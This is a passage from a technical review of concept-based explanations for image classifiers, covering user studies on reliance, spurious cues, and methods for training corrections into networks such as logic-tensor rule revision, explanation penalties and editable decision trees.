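Someone can predict a model's answers and still follow its mistakes. Appropriate reliance means accepting the model's answer when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, so a study has to include both cases. In the experiments by Bogani and colleagues, each participant classified ten emails or ten sparrows, and the model was wrong about two of the ten. The researchers assigned participants at random to different kinds of help:

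| Help from the model | Emails classified correctly | Sparrows classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Label only | 81% | 79% |
| Label and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Label and concepts that people could change | 83% | 83% |

Most of the improvement came with the label. Adding concepts brought a further gain of two to four percentage points, which was not significant in either experiment.

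The results were more encouraging for emails that the model got wrong, where people who saw the concepts classified 68 per cent correctly, against 55 per cent for those who saw only the label. This pattern did not hold for sparrows, where the published averages imply that people who could see the concepts but not change them classified roughly half of the model's mistakes correctly, while people with no help managed about 70 per cent. These differences were not significant, but they don't support the idea that seeing concepts protects people from a model's errors. People who had changed concepts rated the model lower than the label-only group did when asked whether it could outperform a novice, which may be reasonable given that the model is wrong one time in five.

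Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) tested concept bottleneck models in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*. Twelve doctors and trainees with experience in dermatology each diagnosed ten skin pictures. They agreed with the model's first answer 82 per cent of the time when they left its concepts alone and 66 per cent when they changed some. Furby and colleagues suggest that changing concepts helped the experts match their trust to the model's accuracy, which was 70 per cent on these pictures. It is at least as likely that the experts changed concepts where they already doubted the answer. Those who made changes were hardly more accurate overall than those who never did (78.6 against 78.0 per cent).

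In the same paper, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played blackjack with a model that suggested moves. Seeing concepts such as the value of the player's hand raised the share of correct moves from 85 to 91 per cent with an accurate model, and from 78 to 81 per cent with a less accurate one. Each group had only 13 people, and the combined effect just reached significance on a one-sided test. Changing the concepts made people agree with the model more often without making them significantly more accurate, which Furby and colleagues see as a sign of over-trust.

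Logical explanations may be particularly likely to make people rely too much on a model. The survey *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) reports that people in user studies found rule-based explanations persuasive, and that these explanations often increased their reliance on a model even when it was wrong. A rule with a score of 0.98 looks precise, so a user could easily take it for a guarantee.

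### Cues that nobody suspects

The husky test would have been harder if nobody had suspected that the model relied on snow. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this situation in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They added a cue to the training pictures of one class: a text tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. To check whether a model relied on the cue, they added it to pictures of other classes and counted how often the model switched its prediction to the cue's class. A model counted as faulty if it switched more than 85 per cent of the time, and as normal if it switched less than 10 per cent of the time.

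They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Only some participants were warned which cues to look out for. Depending on the condition, participants saw a saliency map, TCAV scores, the most influential training pictures or no explanation. None of the explanations helped people detect the faulty models if they hadn't been warned. Among those who had, only TCAV helped, and only for visible cues.

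Concept probes did better than the alternatives once people knew what to look for. But Wagner's husky test met the one condition under which Adebayo and colleagues found that concepts work, because the cue was visible and the person asking knew about it. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a way to compare how well explanation methods expose unknown cues and argues, more optimistically, that some of them may be effective. Even then, someone has to notice the difference in the explanations and understand what it means.

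### What the vocabulary leaves out

The main limit of concept explanations is that people can only find what their list of concepts can express. If a user probes the wolf classifier for pointed ears, grey coats and yellow eyes, all three may correlate with the label "wolf", and the resulting rules would look sensible even if the classifier relied on snow, because no query would mention it. Wagner and Garcez acknowledge that the concepts in Broden, their source of labelled pictures, may be incomplete.

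A longer list of concepts can allow too many rules for anyone to read. Broden has about 1,190 concepts, which allow some 280 million different rules with three concepts in the condition. Even with a complete vocabulary, the user would therefore have to guess where to look.

The list can also distort what it covers. For the picture in Doran and colleagues' example, Wagner had CLIP choose between several kinds of floor, and it gave linoleum 0.68 and concrete 0.32. Linoleum was an option only because ConceptNet, a database of word meanings, had supplied it. The values must add up to 1, so without linoleum "concrete" would have scored close to 1, and the user would have had no reason to doubt it.

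Explanations can also change with the source of the example pictures. When Ramaswamy and colleagues explained the same scene classifier using two parts of the Broden dataset, the explanation for "hockey arena" included grandstands, goals and ice rinks with one part, and playthings and roads with the other. They also found that many concepts are harder to learn than the classes they are supposed to explain. "Bathroom" was easier to recognise than "toilet", "shower" or "bathtub", which makes it doubtful that the network identifies bathrooms by first finding those objects.

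One response is to let a program find the concepts, as ACE, CRAFT and VisionLogic do. This removes the need to think of snow in advance, but someone still has to look at the highlighted regions and name them. Two recent projects studied whether people can. *ConEx* asked 58 people which concepts they recognised and compared the words they used, and *FaCT* (2025) collected 38 survey responses on whether its concepts were interpretable. Agreement on a name is useful, but the name can still be wrong. Geng and colleagues found a feature that responded to both fox ears and the tops of churches, perhaps because both are triangular. A person who had seen only the fox pictures would confidently call it "fox ears".

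Another response is to report how much of a class score the listed concepts fail to explain. Interpretable basis decomposition, one of the methods that Ramaswamy and colleagues examined, splits the score into contributions from named concepts and an unexplained residual. Suppose a wolf score of 4.0 consists of 1.2 for "dog-like", 0.8 for "grey coat", 0.5 for "pointed ears" and a residual of 1.5. The user can see that more than a third of the score is unexplained, but not which concepts are missing. A small residual can also mislead. Suppose the 1.5 comes from snow, which is not on the list. If "pine tree" is listed and most snowy pictures contain pines, the method may wrongly attribute nearly all of the 1.5 to pines, leaving almost no residual.

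### A checklist for an explanation

Teso and colleagues cite general principles for explanations that people are meant to act on. Such explanations should be faithful to the model, leave out nothing important and not overwhelm the user. The following checks apply these principles to concept explanations.

- Decide what the explanation is for. If the question is how often the model is right, use correct labels and measure accuracy.
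- Count the pictures that meet the rule's condition, and look at some of them.
- Remove or change the concept in the picture and see whether the answer changes. If it does not, the rule describes a coincidence.
- Repeat the query on a random half of the pictures, and refit the probes with examples from another source. The explanation should survive both.
- Collect the model's mistakes and look for anything they share that is not on the list of concepts. LIME or an automatic method can suggest candidates.
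- Show people eight concepts or fewer where possible, and never more than 32.
- Ask people who have seen the explanation to predict the model's answers to new pictures, including some that it gets wrong. Compare them with people who have seen only the pictures and the model's answers. If the two groups do equally well, the explanation has not improved anyone's judgement of the model.

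## Training a correction into the network

If a user decides that a network's answer is wrong, or right for a bad reason, they can write the behaviour they want as a formula and train the network to satisfy it. This training changes the network's weights, so it can affect every later picture, including those the user had no complaint about, whereas correcting a concept value in a concept bottleneck model affects only one picture.

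### The revision algorithm

The revision algorithm that Wagner and Garcez published in March 2021 follows the neurosymbolic cycle. In each round, the program adds to the knowledge base K every query that scores below the user's threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, this would include the quagga rule, whose initial truth value was 0.09. The user also runs a separate explanation method, such as SHAP, which divides a prediction into contributions from individual inputs. If this reveals unwanted behaviour, the user writes a formula against it.

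Training then resumes from the saved weights and searches for θ* = argmax Sat(K), where θ is the set of trainable weights and Sat(K) is the combined truth value of all formulas in K. In practice, gradient descent minimises 1 − Sat(K). Afterwards the user queries the network again and decides whether to start another round.

Resuming from the saved weights is faster than training from scratch, and the concept probes may remain valid. A network trained from scratch would probably represent stripes in a different direction, so the old stripe probe would be useless on it.

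In the experiments with concepts, Wagner stops training when the combined truth value has not risen for five epochs (passes through the data), or after 50 epochs at most. This rule does not depend on accuracy, so the user has to measure that separately.

A revision can also introduce a new predicate. The user could give the network an extra output unit for "quagga", train it on a few examples, and add the rule that no quagga is a zebra.

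### Weighing the data against the rules

Besides labelled examples written as formulas, Wagner allows any existing loss L to be added to the knowledge base with the truth value 1 − L. This works only if L stays between 0 and 1, and the negative logarithm can exceed 1. For example, if the output for the correct label is 0.3, the loss is 1.2 and the truth value would be −0.2.

The original version of LTN treats all formulas alike, which makes the balance between data and rules depend on how many formulas the user happens to write. One of the fairness experiments has two formulas for the labels and five for fairness. With a plain mean over formulas, the labels would count for only two sevenths of the total. Wagner therefore computes one truth value for the data and another for the general rules, and combines them:

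Sat(K) = (w₁ Sat(data) + w₂ Sat(rules)) / (w₁ + w₂)

The two weights are equal by default. Wagner argues that this prevents either kind of information from dominating, and that the weights would make no difference if the network satisfied every formula completely. Networks rarely do so on real data, so the weights usually matter.

Suppose the labels have a truth value of 0.95 and a new rule has 0.09. With equal weights, the total is 0.52. A revision that raised the rule to 0.94 but reduced the labels to 0.70 would raise the total to 0.82. With a weight of w₁ = 4 on the labels and w₂ = 1 on the rule, the same revision would lower the total from 0.78 to 0.75.

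The formula for combining truth values also determines how much weight each one gets in training. If the user combines the same two values with the mean of errors and p = 2, the gradient on each is proportional to its error. The error is 0.05 for the labels and 0.91 for the rule, so the rule initially has about 18 times as much influence as the labels.

### The quagga revision

To correct the quagga's label, Wagner and Garcez used the probes for "black and white" and "colourful" and added this rule, in which bw stands for "black and white":

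∀x: equid(x) ∧ stripe(x) ∧ ¬bw(x) → ¬zebra(x)

After five iterations of further training, the rule's truth value rose from 0.09 to 0.94. The network's zebra score for the quagga picture was 0.08, so it no longer classified the animal as a zebra. The value of "equid and striped" for the same picture was still 0.97.

The last two figures are the most informative. The zebra score of 0.08 means that the label changed, and the value of 0.97 means that the network still detected the stripes and the horse-like shape, so it did not satisfy the rule by losing either concept. But Wagner and Garcez don't give the revised value of "black and white". This matters little for the quagga, whose label changed anyway, but elsewhere in the collection, part of the rise to 0.94 could have come from the probe starting to classify brown animals as black and white.

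How much the 0.97 shows depends on which weights were retrained, which neither the papers nor the thesis specifies. If only the final classifier was retrained and the probes were kept fixed, the 0.97 was guaranteed, because the classifier comes after the layer the probes usually read and retraining it could not have changed the concept values. If the whole network was retrained, the 0.97 is a real finding.

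They also report no accuracy for the other classes, or even for ordinary zebras. This is a serious gap because the rule's conclusion is "not a zebra", so a network that never used the label "zebra" would satisfy it perfectly. Wagner interprets the rise to 0.94 as showing that the network now counts only black and white animals as zebras, but this is true only if the network still recognises black and white zebras.

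The experiment also has no control run. The obvious control would be to train on a few quagga pictures labeled "not a zebra" in the ordinary way for the same five iterations. If this gave the same result, the logical rule would have contributed only a convenient way to state the request.

Five iterations can change a great deal. Wagner used the Adam optimiser with a learning rate of 0.01. Adam scales the step for each weight by the size of its recent gradients, so at first every weight moves by about 0.01 per step, however small its gradient. If an iteration is one step, five of them can change each weight by about 0.05. The zebra unit in GoogLeNet receives 1,024 activations, none of them negative. If they average 0.4, lowering every weight by 0.05 reduces the zebra score, before conversion to a probability, by about 20, and hardly any zebra would keep its label.

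### Two ways to satisfy an implication

Training can make an implication truer by raising the value of its conclusion or by lowering the value of its condition. For the quagga, the user wants only the first, because the animal is striped and only the label is in dispute.

Suppose the quagga meets the condition to degree a = 0.97, and the conclusion "not a zebra" has the value c = 0.05. The Reichenbach implication, 1 − a + ac, gives the rule a truth value of 0.08. Its gradient is −(1 − c) = −0.95 for the condition and a = 0.97 for the conclusion. Training therefore pushes down the condition, that the animal is striped, horse-like and not black and white, almost as strongly as it pushes up the conclusion. If the two truth values were adjusted directly in small steps along this gradient, the conclusion would reach 1 just as the condition fell to 0.20. The network would give the label the user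 wanted but would have largely lost the concepts that justified it.

The condition also has three parts, and lowering any one of them is enough. If each part is 0.99, the gradient on each is about −0.93.

Training a real network adjusts its weights, and the gradient reaches them through the sigmoid function that produces each truth value. The sigmoid multiplies the gradient by p(1 − p), where p is the current truth value, so values near 0 or 1 are hard to change. In the example above, the size of the gradient is 0.97 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.046 on the raw zebra score and 0.93 × 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.009 on the raw stripe score, so the zebra label is about five times easier to change than the stripes.

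The advantage reverses when the network gives the label a value closer to 1 than the concept. If "zebra" has the value 0.99 and "striped" 0.80, with the other two parts still at 0.99, the gradient on the raw stripe score is 20 times the one on the raw zebra score. A faintly striped animal with a very high zebra score is the kind of case a user might want to correct, and it is also where training is most likely to remove the wrong thing. (With Adam, even the smaller gradient can produce a full-sized step if the probe's own weights are trainable.)

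### The raven paradox in training

The same ambiguity is behind the analysis of ravens by van Krieken and colleagues. Suppose the rule is that all ravens are black, and a network reports a raven that is not black. There are four possible responses:

- Trust "raven" and change the colour to black. Logicians call this inference modus ponens.
- Trust "not black" and conclude that the object is not a raven, which is modus tollens.
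- Distrust both, and conclude that it is a black object of some other kind.
- Accept it as an exception and change nothing.

Van Krieken and colleagues argue that the second response is usually right, because there are far more things that are neither black nor ravens than there are ravens. They tested this on handwritten digits, with labels for only 1 per cent of the training pictures and rules such as "if x is a three and y is a three, they are the same digit". Under the Reichenbach implication, 91 per cent of the gradient went to the conditions of the rules, and 98 per cent of that was in the right direction. The remaining 9 per cent went to the conclusions, and 73 per cent of that was in the right direction.

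These results support using the Reichenbach implication to learn from unlabelled pictures, but the quagga revision is a different task because the user has already looked at the animal and confirmed the condition. The network should therefore apply modus ponens and change its conclusion. A gradient that mostly corrects conditions helps while the network is still learning to recognise digits, but it could do harm when someone wants to change what follows from a concept the network already detects correctly.

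Wagner discusses the paradox and proposes adding the reversed rule, "whatever is not black is not a raven", together with plenty of examples of such things. The examples may help, but with the Reichenbach implication, adding the reversed rule alone only counts the original rule twice. The reversed rule's truth value is 1 − (1 − c) + (1 − c)(1 − a), which simplifies to 1 − a + ac, the same as the original rule's, so the gradients are also the same.

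### Protecting the concepts

The most direct way to keep the concept values from changing is to freeze the probes and every layer up to and including the one they use, and to train only the later layers. If the probes use the layer just before the classifier, changing the classifier alone must be enough to make the correction. It should be enough for the quagga, because if a linear probe can accurately detect "black and white", a linear classifier can use the same information. The user could even add a multiple of the probe's weights to those of the zebra unit and adjust the bias, which is the same kind of edit as changing one weight in a concept bottleneck.

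Freezing only the probes is not enough, because training can still change the activations they receive. In the earlier two-unit example, the zebra score is 2z₁ + z₂, and the stripe probe has weights (3, −1) and bias −1. If the quagga's activations are (1, 1), the values are 0.95 for "zebra" and 0.73 for "striped". If training then changes the earlier layers so that z₁ falls to 0, the zebra value drops to 0.73 and the stripe value drops to 0.12, even though the probe has not changed.

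When the earlier layers have to change, the user can refit the probes on the revised network with the original example pictures. If the old stripe probe now gives a low value and the refitted one a high value, the network still represents stripes, but in a different direction. If both values are low, the revision has probably damaged the concept.

Supervising the concepts during training helps prevent such damage. The user adds the probe's labelled examples to the knowledge base as formulas ("every picture in this set is striped"), and any loss of the concept then lowers the combined truth value. The best examples are striped animals that are not zebras, since the rule is most likely to damage the concept on these. But labelling every picture that meets the rule's condition would make the rule almost redundant, because the user could label those pictures "not a zebra" directly. The rule saves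 work only if the probes can find most of the relevant pictures without the user's labels.

Another option is to change the implication operator. The table below gives the gradients for the quagga (a = 0.97, c = 0.05) and for an ordinary zebra, which hardly meets the condition because it is black and white (a = 0.05, c = 0.02). Each pair gives the gradient on the condition, then the gradient on the conclusion. The last column gives the accuracy that van Krieken and colleagues obtained on the digits; training without rules reached 95.2 per cent.

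| Operator | Quagga | Ordinary zebra | Accuracy on digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reichenbach: 1 − a + ac | −0.95, 0.97 | −0.98, 0.05 | 96.3% |
| Łukasiewicz: 1 − a + c, at most 1 | −1, 1 | −1, 1 | 96.0% |
| Kleene-Dienes: the larger of 1 − a and c | 0, 1 | −1, 0 | 95.7% |
| Goguen: c/a, or 1 if a ≤ c | −0.05, 1.03 | −8, 20 | 93.6% |
| Gödel: c, or 1 if a ≤ c | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 90.5% |
| Reichenbach with the condition held constant | 0, 0.97 | 0, 0.05 | not tested |
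| Guarded rule, cut-off 0.5 | 0, 1 | left out | not tested |

The Gödel implication never changes the condition, which seems ideal for the quagga, but it pushes just as hard to remove the label from a real zebra as from the quagga. The Goguen implication pushes about 20 times harder on the zebra than on the quagga. Kleene-Dienes narrowly gives the right result here. If "not a zebra" had started at 0.02 instead of 0.05, the whole gradient would have gone to the quagga's condition.

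The last two rows suit a correction better. Holding the condition constant means the program uses its value but passes no gradient back through it. A guarded rule selects the pictures that meet the condition and trains only on "not a zebra" for those. Neither method rewards the network for losing the concept, although changes to shared layers can still affect it. Van Krieken and colleagues warn against just removing the gradient on conditions, because that gradient was usually correct in their task. Their warning applies less to a rule whose condition the user has checked. Before training with a guarded rule, the user should look through the selected pictures, since any zebra that the "black and white" probe misses will be trained as a non-zebra.

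### Forgetting

Even if the concepts remain intact, the correction can damage other behaviour that relies on the same weights. When new training destroys much of what a network had learned, this is called catastrophic forgetting. Wagner and Garcez mention it as a common result of ordinary retraining, and present training guided by extracted explanations as an improvement. But a logical rule protects only the behaviour it covers, and starting from saved weights doesn't prevent training from changing them.

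The two-unit network shows how this can happen. An ordinary zebra has the activations (1.2, 0.4) and the quagga (1, 1), so the score 2z₁ + z₂ gives them probabilities of 0.94 and 0.95. Suppose only the weights 2 and 1 can change, and the quagga is the only training picture. Its activations are equal, so gradient descent lowers both weights by the same amount. When the quagga's probability reaches 0.08, the weights are −0.72 and −1.72, and the ordinary zebra's probability has fallen to 0.17, although the rule was not meant to apply to it.

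Weights of 4.72 and −7.16 are a better solution, because they also give the quagga 0.08 but leave the zebra at 0.94. Both solutions satisfy the rule equally well, since its condition excludes black and white animals. Training can find the better one only if the data include ordinary zebras with their correct label.

The simplest precaution is therefore to mix old training pictures with the new rule, as the fairness experiments did by keeping the labels in the knowledge base. If the original data are no longer available, the user can keep a copy of the old network, run it on a varied collection of pictures, and train the revised network to reproduce its answers wherever the rule does not apply. This also preserves the old network's other mistakes, which the user didn't ask to change. Training fewer weights also limits the damage. The user should compare accuracy before and after for each class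 separately. GoogLeNet has 1,000 classes, so on a balanced test set, misclassifying every zebra would lower overall accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points.

### Conflicting rules and the choice of weight

The revision algorithm only adds formulas to the knowledge base, so an old rule can contradict a new one. Suppose K already contains "every striped equid is a zebra", and the user adds the quagga rule. For a quagga that fully meets the conditions of both rules and has a zebra value of z, the old rule has the truth value z and the new one 1 − z. Their plain mean is 0.5 for every z, so training on it doesn't change z. The mean of errors with p = 2 is highest at z = 0.5, so training moves z toward a value that doesn't settle whether the quagga is a zebra.

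The network can satisfy both rules completely only by ceasing to detect the stripes. If stripe(x) falls to 0, neither rule's condition holds, so both rules have the value 1. A contradiction therefore pushes training strongly toward damaging the concept. Before retraining, the user should replace the old rule with one that covers only black and white animals. More generally, for each kind of case that matters, they should check that some label satisfies all the rules when the concepts have their correct values.

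Rules that don't contradict each other can still compete with the data, and the right weight for a rule can't be calculated in advance. Van Krieken and colleagues gave the rules a weight of 10 with the product operators and 1 with the other matched sets of operators they compared. They describe each formula as a separate objective and warn that the weights need a lot of tuning, because different weights can lead to very different training behaviour. A practical approach is to train several copies of the network from the same saved parameters, each with a different rule weight, and measure the rule's guarded truth value and the accuracy for each class on held-out pictures. The user can then choose the smallest weight that makes the correction reliable, if the loss of accuracy elsewhere is acceptable.

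A user who writes a rule to overrule the original labels should keep control of its weight. Van Krieken and colleagues suggest that learning the rule weights together with the network could remove the need for tuning, but the network could then learn to ignore the user's correction. KENN, a method that adjusts a network's predictions to fit a set of rules, learns each rule's weight from the training data. Wagner objects that it can reduce its loss by ignoring a rule that the data contradict.

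### Other logic-based losses

Wagner and Garcez acknowledge that LTN is one of several methods they could have used to train with rules. Semantic loss, which Xu and colleagues introduced in 2018, treats the network's outputs as independent probabilities of yes-or-no values. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that these values together satisfy the rule.

If the whole condition is treated as one yes-or-no value, the probability that the implication holds for the quagga is 1 − 0.97 × 0.95 = 0.08, the same as its Reichenbach truth value, and the loss is 2.54. Taking the logarithm divides both gradients by this probability, so lowering the condition and raising the conclusion reduce the loss at rates of 12.1 and 12.4. Semantic loss therefore produces much larger gradients than LTN when a rule is almost completely false, but the ratio between the gradients for the concept and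 the label is the same. Because the two methods are similar, Van Krieken and colleagues also conclude that semantic loss probably shares many of the practical problems of fuzzy logic. Like other exact probabilistic methods, it handles repeated symbols correctly but can require a lot of computation when a rule involves many facts.

A 2016 method by Hu and colleagues first adjusts the network's outputs to fit the rules, then trains the network to imitate the adjusted outputs. This is useful for revision because the user can inspect the adjusted outputs before any weights change. If the method adjusts only the labels, the rule does not directly change the network's concepts.

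Minervini and colleagues (2017) address the shortage of relevant pictures by using gradient descent to search for artificial inputs that break the rules, and then training the network on those inputs. This could help with an extinct animal that few people ever photographed, although an artificial input that breaks the quagga rule may not look like a quagga.

How much rules improve learning depends on the alternatives. In their best run on the digits, van Krieken and colleagues combined two sets of rules and reached 98.0 per cent accuracy, compared with 95.2 per cent without rules. But they note that Ladder Networks, an earlier method that uses no logic, reached 98.9 per cent with 100 labelled pictures, about a sixth as many as they used.

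## Other ways to give a correction

To correct a network with a logical rule, the user has to write the formula, choose its weight and keep the training from damaging the concepts used in the formula. Other methods let people mark a bad explanation, teach a program in conversation, rewrite its rules directly, or submit a flawed set of rules for automatic repair.

Much of this work belongs to explanatory interactive learning, in which a person corrects a model's explanations as well as its answers. *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) describes it as a loop. The model picks an example, predicts its label and explains the prediction. The person corrects the label, the explanation or both, and the model retrains on the corrections. Corrected labels alone can't repair a model that is right for a bad reason. If a classifier recognizes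 wolves by the snow around them, it labels every wolf on snow correctly, so someone who checks only the labels finds nothing to correct in those pictures.

Teso and colleagues trace the approach to EluciDebug, a program that sorted emails into categories such as "work" and "personal". It showed users how much weight each word carried for each category and let them raise or lower those weights directly. A deep network has no single weight for "snow", so its users need a less direct way to correct it.

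### Penalising a wrong explanation

The usual way is to add a penalty to the loss. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, let a person mark the parts of each input that should not matter. If Aₙd is 1 where the person has marked input d of example n, and 0 elsewhere, the loss is

L = −Σₙ Σₖ yₙₖ ln ŷₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙ Σd (Aₙd · ∂/∂xₙd Σₖ ln ŷₙₖ)² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

where ŷₙₖ is the predicted probability of class k and yₙₖ is 1 for the correct class. The part before λ₁ is the ordinary loss on the labels, and the part after λ₂ keeps the network's weights θ small. The part in between grows when a small change to a marked input would change the output. Ross and colleagues recommend choosing λ₁ so that this penalty and the label loss are of similar size, which in most of their experiments meant a value of 1,000.

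Suppose a wolf-or-husky classifier has an input that measures snow, with a weight of 4 in the wolf score. For a wolf on snow with a predicted wolf probability of p = 0.9, the gradient inside the penalty is 4 × (1 − 2 × 0.9) = −3.2, and its square is 10.24. If training lowers the weight of snow to 1 and the classifier gets the same 0.9 from the shape of the muzzle, the square falls to 0.64. The label loss is the same in both cases, so only the penalty is lower when the classifier relies on the muzzle instead of the snow. With two classes, the factor 1 − 2p is zero at p = 0.5, so the penalty has no effect on pictures the classifier is undecided about.

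Ross and colleagues penalise irrelevant inputs instead of rewarding relevant ones because nobody knows in advance how large the gradient on a relevant input should be. Friedrich and colleagues compared the two approaches on pictures of clothing with a misleading square added. Without feedback, test accuracy was 58.3 per cent. The penalty raised it to 89.4 per cent, about the same as training on pictures without squares, while a method that rewards attention to the right region left it at 58.2 per cent. On handwritten digits with the same kind of square, however, the same method raised accuracy from 78.9 to 96.6 per cent.

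The penalty can also improve a model's explanations more than it improves the model. On the digits, Friedrich and colleagues scored how strongly explanations pointed to the square. With input gradients, which the penalty acts on directly, the score fell from 23.1 to 0, but with LIME it fell only from 59.8 to 32.1. A user should check the revised model with an explanation method that wasn't used to train it.

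People may not need to mark every picture, which would take a long time. In a test with small coloured grids, Ross and colleagues switched a network from one rule to another by marking about 1,000 examples, or 5 per cent of the data. When every training batch included marked examples, 50 were enough. The penalty is soft because human marks may be imprecise. Unless λ₁ is large, a network can still use a wrongly marked input if doing so improves its label predictions enough.

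For users who can't say which reasons are wrong, Ross and colleagues train a series of networks, each penalised for using the inputs its predecessors relied on most. An expert then chooses among the networks. On the coloured grids, the first two networks found the two valid rules, and the third did no better than guessing.

### When the misleading feature has no pixels of its own

Marking pixels works for a square in a corner, but a colour covers the same pixels as the object it belongs to. Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting (2021), in *Right for the Right Concept*, built the CLEVR-Hans data set to study this problem. It contains computer-generated scenes of simple objects, and its name refers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's body language. The smaller version has three classes:

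| Class | What defines it | Misleading feature in training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A large cube and a large cylinder | The large cube is always grey |
| 2 | A small sphere and a small metal cube | The small sphere is always metal |
| 3 | A large blue sphere and a small yellow sphere | None |

In the test pictures, the cube can have any colour and the small sphere can be metal or rubber. An ordinary image classifier reached 99.6 per cent accuracy on held-out pictures with the misleading features, but only 70.3 per cent on the test pictures. Stammer and colleagues then simulated a user who outlined the relevant objects, and trained the classifier to make its saliency maps match the outlines. The maps improved, but accuracy rose only to 70.8 per cent. A saliency map can show that the network is responding to the cube, but not whether it is responding to the cube's shape or its grey colour.

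Their alternative was a model in two parts. One part, which they trained beforehand on labelled scenes, turns the picture into a table listing each object's shape, size, colour, material and position. The other part classifies the scene from the table. A person can then object to "grey" without objecting to "cube". The table below gives accuracy on test pictures, including a harder version of the data with seven classes:

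| Model | Three classes | Seven classes |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifier | 70.3% | 84.5% |
| Image classifier with pixel feedback | 70.8% | 89.3% |
| Two-part model | 81.7% | 91.0% |
| Two-part model with concept feedback | 91.3% | 95.0% |

The two-part model also learned the misleading features, so named concepts did not prevent the problem. They did make feedback more effective on the three-class data. However, the simulated user supplied the complete definition of every class, and someone with those definitions and the table of objects could write the classifier by hand.

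The more realistic test used one general instruction, that grey should never matter. Stammer and colleagues applied the penalty from Ross and colleagues to the "grey" entry of every object in every scene. Accuracy on class 1 rose from 53.0 to 83.5 per cent, but overall accuracy rose only from 81.7 to 83.3. If the overall figure is the average of the three equally large classes, accuracy on the other two must have fallen from about 96 to 83 per cent. Stammer and colleagues call the overall result a minor advantage and do not mention a loss on the other classes. The revised model's results also varied considerably between training runs, with standard deviations of 8 points for class 1 and 6 overall.

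The instruction "ignore colour" would have been wrong here, because colour defines class 3. An instruction about what to ignore is also hard to express as the kind of rule constraint Wagner and Garcez use. Here, the user would need a formula about pairs of scenes that differ only in whether an object is grey, and examples of such pairs.

### Correcting a learner in conversation

A correction given as a penalty takes effect only after retraining. *Learning Visually Grounded Domain Ontologies via Embodied Conversation and Explanation* (Park, Lascarides and Ramamoorthy, 2025) presents a learner that can use a correction on the next picture. The learner has to recognise types of toy truck in a simulated environment, and it starts without knowing what types exist or which parts distinguish them.

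The teacher shows the learner a truck and asks what it is. If the answer is wrong, the teacher gives the right type and asks for the reason. Suppose the learner answered "dump truck" because it had detected a dumper, the tipping container at the back. The teacher's reply depends on where the mistake lies:

- If the part is not a dumper, the teacher points this out, and the learner stores the part as a negative example of "dumper".
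- If the part is a dumper but the vehicle is a container truck, the teacher explains that container trucks have dumpers too. The teacher then adds a rule that separates the two types by their cabins.
- If the learner can't give a reason, the teacher states which parts distinguish the two types.

None of these replies requires gradient descent. The learner recognises parts by comparing them with stored examples, and it combines the result with its stored rules each time it sees a truck. A new example or rule therefore takes effect immediately and, unlike a test-time intervention on a concept bottleneck, also applies to later pictures.

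Park and colleagues compared three ways of teaching learners to identify types of truck. They counted each learner's mistakes over 120 trucks and repeated the test with 30 random sequences. One learner received only the correct types, another also received rules about parts, and the third received rules and corrections to its explanations. With four types of truck and learners that were initially poor at recognising parts, the learner that received rules and corrections made the fewest mistakes, and the one that received only the types made the most. All the differences were significant (p < 0.000001).

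With five types, some of which shared parts, the learner with poor part recognition made more mistakes with rules alone than without them, probably because it confused the two kinds of cabin. Correcting its explanations made it do marginally better than the learner that received only the types. These corrections were significantly better than rules alone when initial part recognition was poor or moderate (p = 0.015 and 0.005), but not when it was already good (p = 0.187). Similarly, a rule about zebras is only useful if the probes for its concepts are accurate.

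The teacher needs no knowledge of machine learning but has to be available whenever the learner makes a mistake. In the experiments, a program played the teacher and never made an error. Park and colleagues assume that the teacher's rules are always correct. Their learner would adopt a false rule as quickly as a true one, and it has no procedure for withdrawing a rule.

### Editing the rules people see

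In conversation, the teacher discovers the learner's rules one mistake at a time. CoExplain, the program presented in *Editable XAI* (Chen, Bai and colleagues, 2026), shows the user all the rules at once, as a decision tree that imitates a neural network. The user can change the tree, and CoExplain converts the new version back into a network.

The conversion gives each test in the tree two units. For "age is at least 40", one unit computes σ(age − 40) and the other σ(40 − age). The network combines the tests along a branch with the Łukasiewicz "and", then adds the scores of branches that lead to the same answer. Suppose the tree predicts a high income for people who are at least 40 and work at least 45 hours a week. A person aged 50 who works 46 hours gets about 1.00 and 0.73 on the two tests, so "high income" scores 1.00 + 0.73 − 1 = 0.73.

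The conversion that Chen and colleagues call exact is exact only if each test returns a strict yes or no. The sigmoid gives intermediate scores to cases near a threshold. If a person passes three tests in a row by one unit each, every test scores 0.73 and the branch scores 0.19. The branch for failing the first test scores higher, at 0.27, so the network can give the opposite answer to the tree.

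Once the tree has become a network, CoExplain can train it on data to suggest improvements. One setting adjusts only the thresholds, and the user can lock any of them. Another can also add, remove or rearrange tests. The user controls how much the new tree may differ from the old one, and can accept all or part of the suggestion.

Chen and colleagues tested this with 43 people from a university, who worked on predicting income, house prices and heart disease. Each participant received a guideline rule based on one part of the data, while the original model had learned from a different part, so that the two would disagree. Fifteen participants could only read the tree, 14 could edit it by hand, and 14 could edit it with CoExplain's suggestions.

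| Average result | Read only | Edit by hand | Edit with suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's answer predicted correctly: income | 77.1% | 87.5% | 91.9% |
| Model's answer predicted correctly: house prices | 61.9% | 89.6% | 87.6% |
| Model's answer predicted correctly: heart disease | 74.4% | 92.8% | 93.9% |
| Model's accuracy on the original kind of data | 78.9% | 59.8% | 69.9% |
| Model's accuracy on the guideline's kind of data | 49.5% | 71.4% | 75.7% |
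| Number of edits | – | 14.1 | 9.0 |
| Minutes spent editing | – | 7.2 | 3.4 |

Participants who edited the tree were much better at predicting the model's answers. Chen and colleagues attribute this to active engagement, but these participants were predicting a model they had largely written themselves. One said they knew the rule well "because I created it". The result shows that people understand their own rules, but not whether editing helps them understand a network someone else trained.

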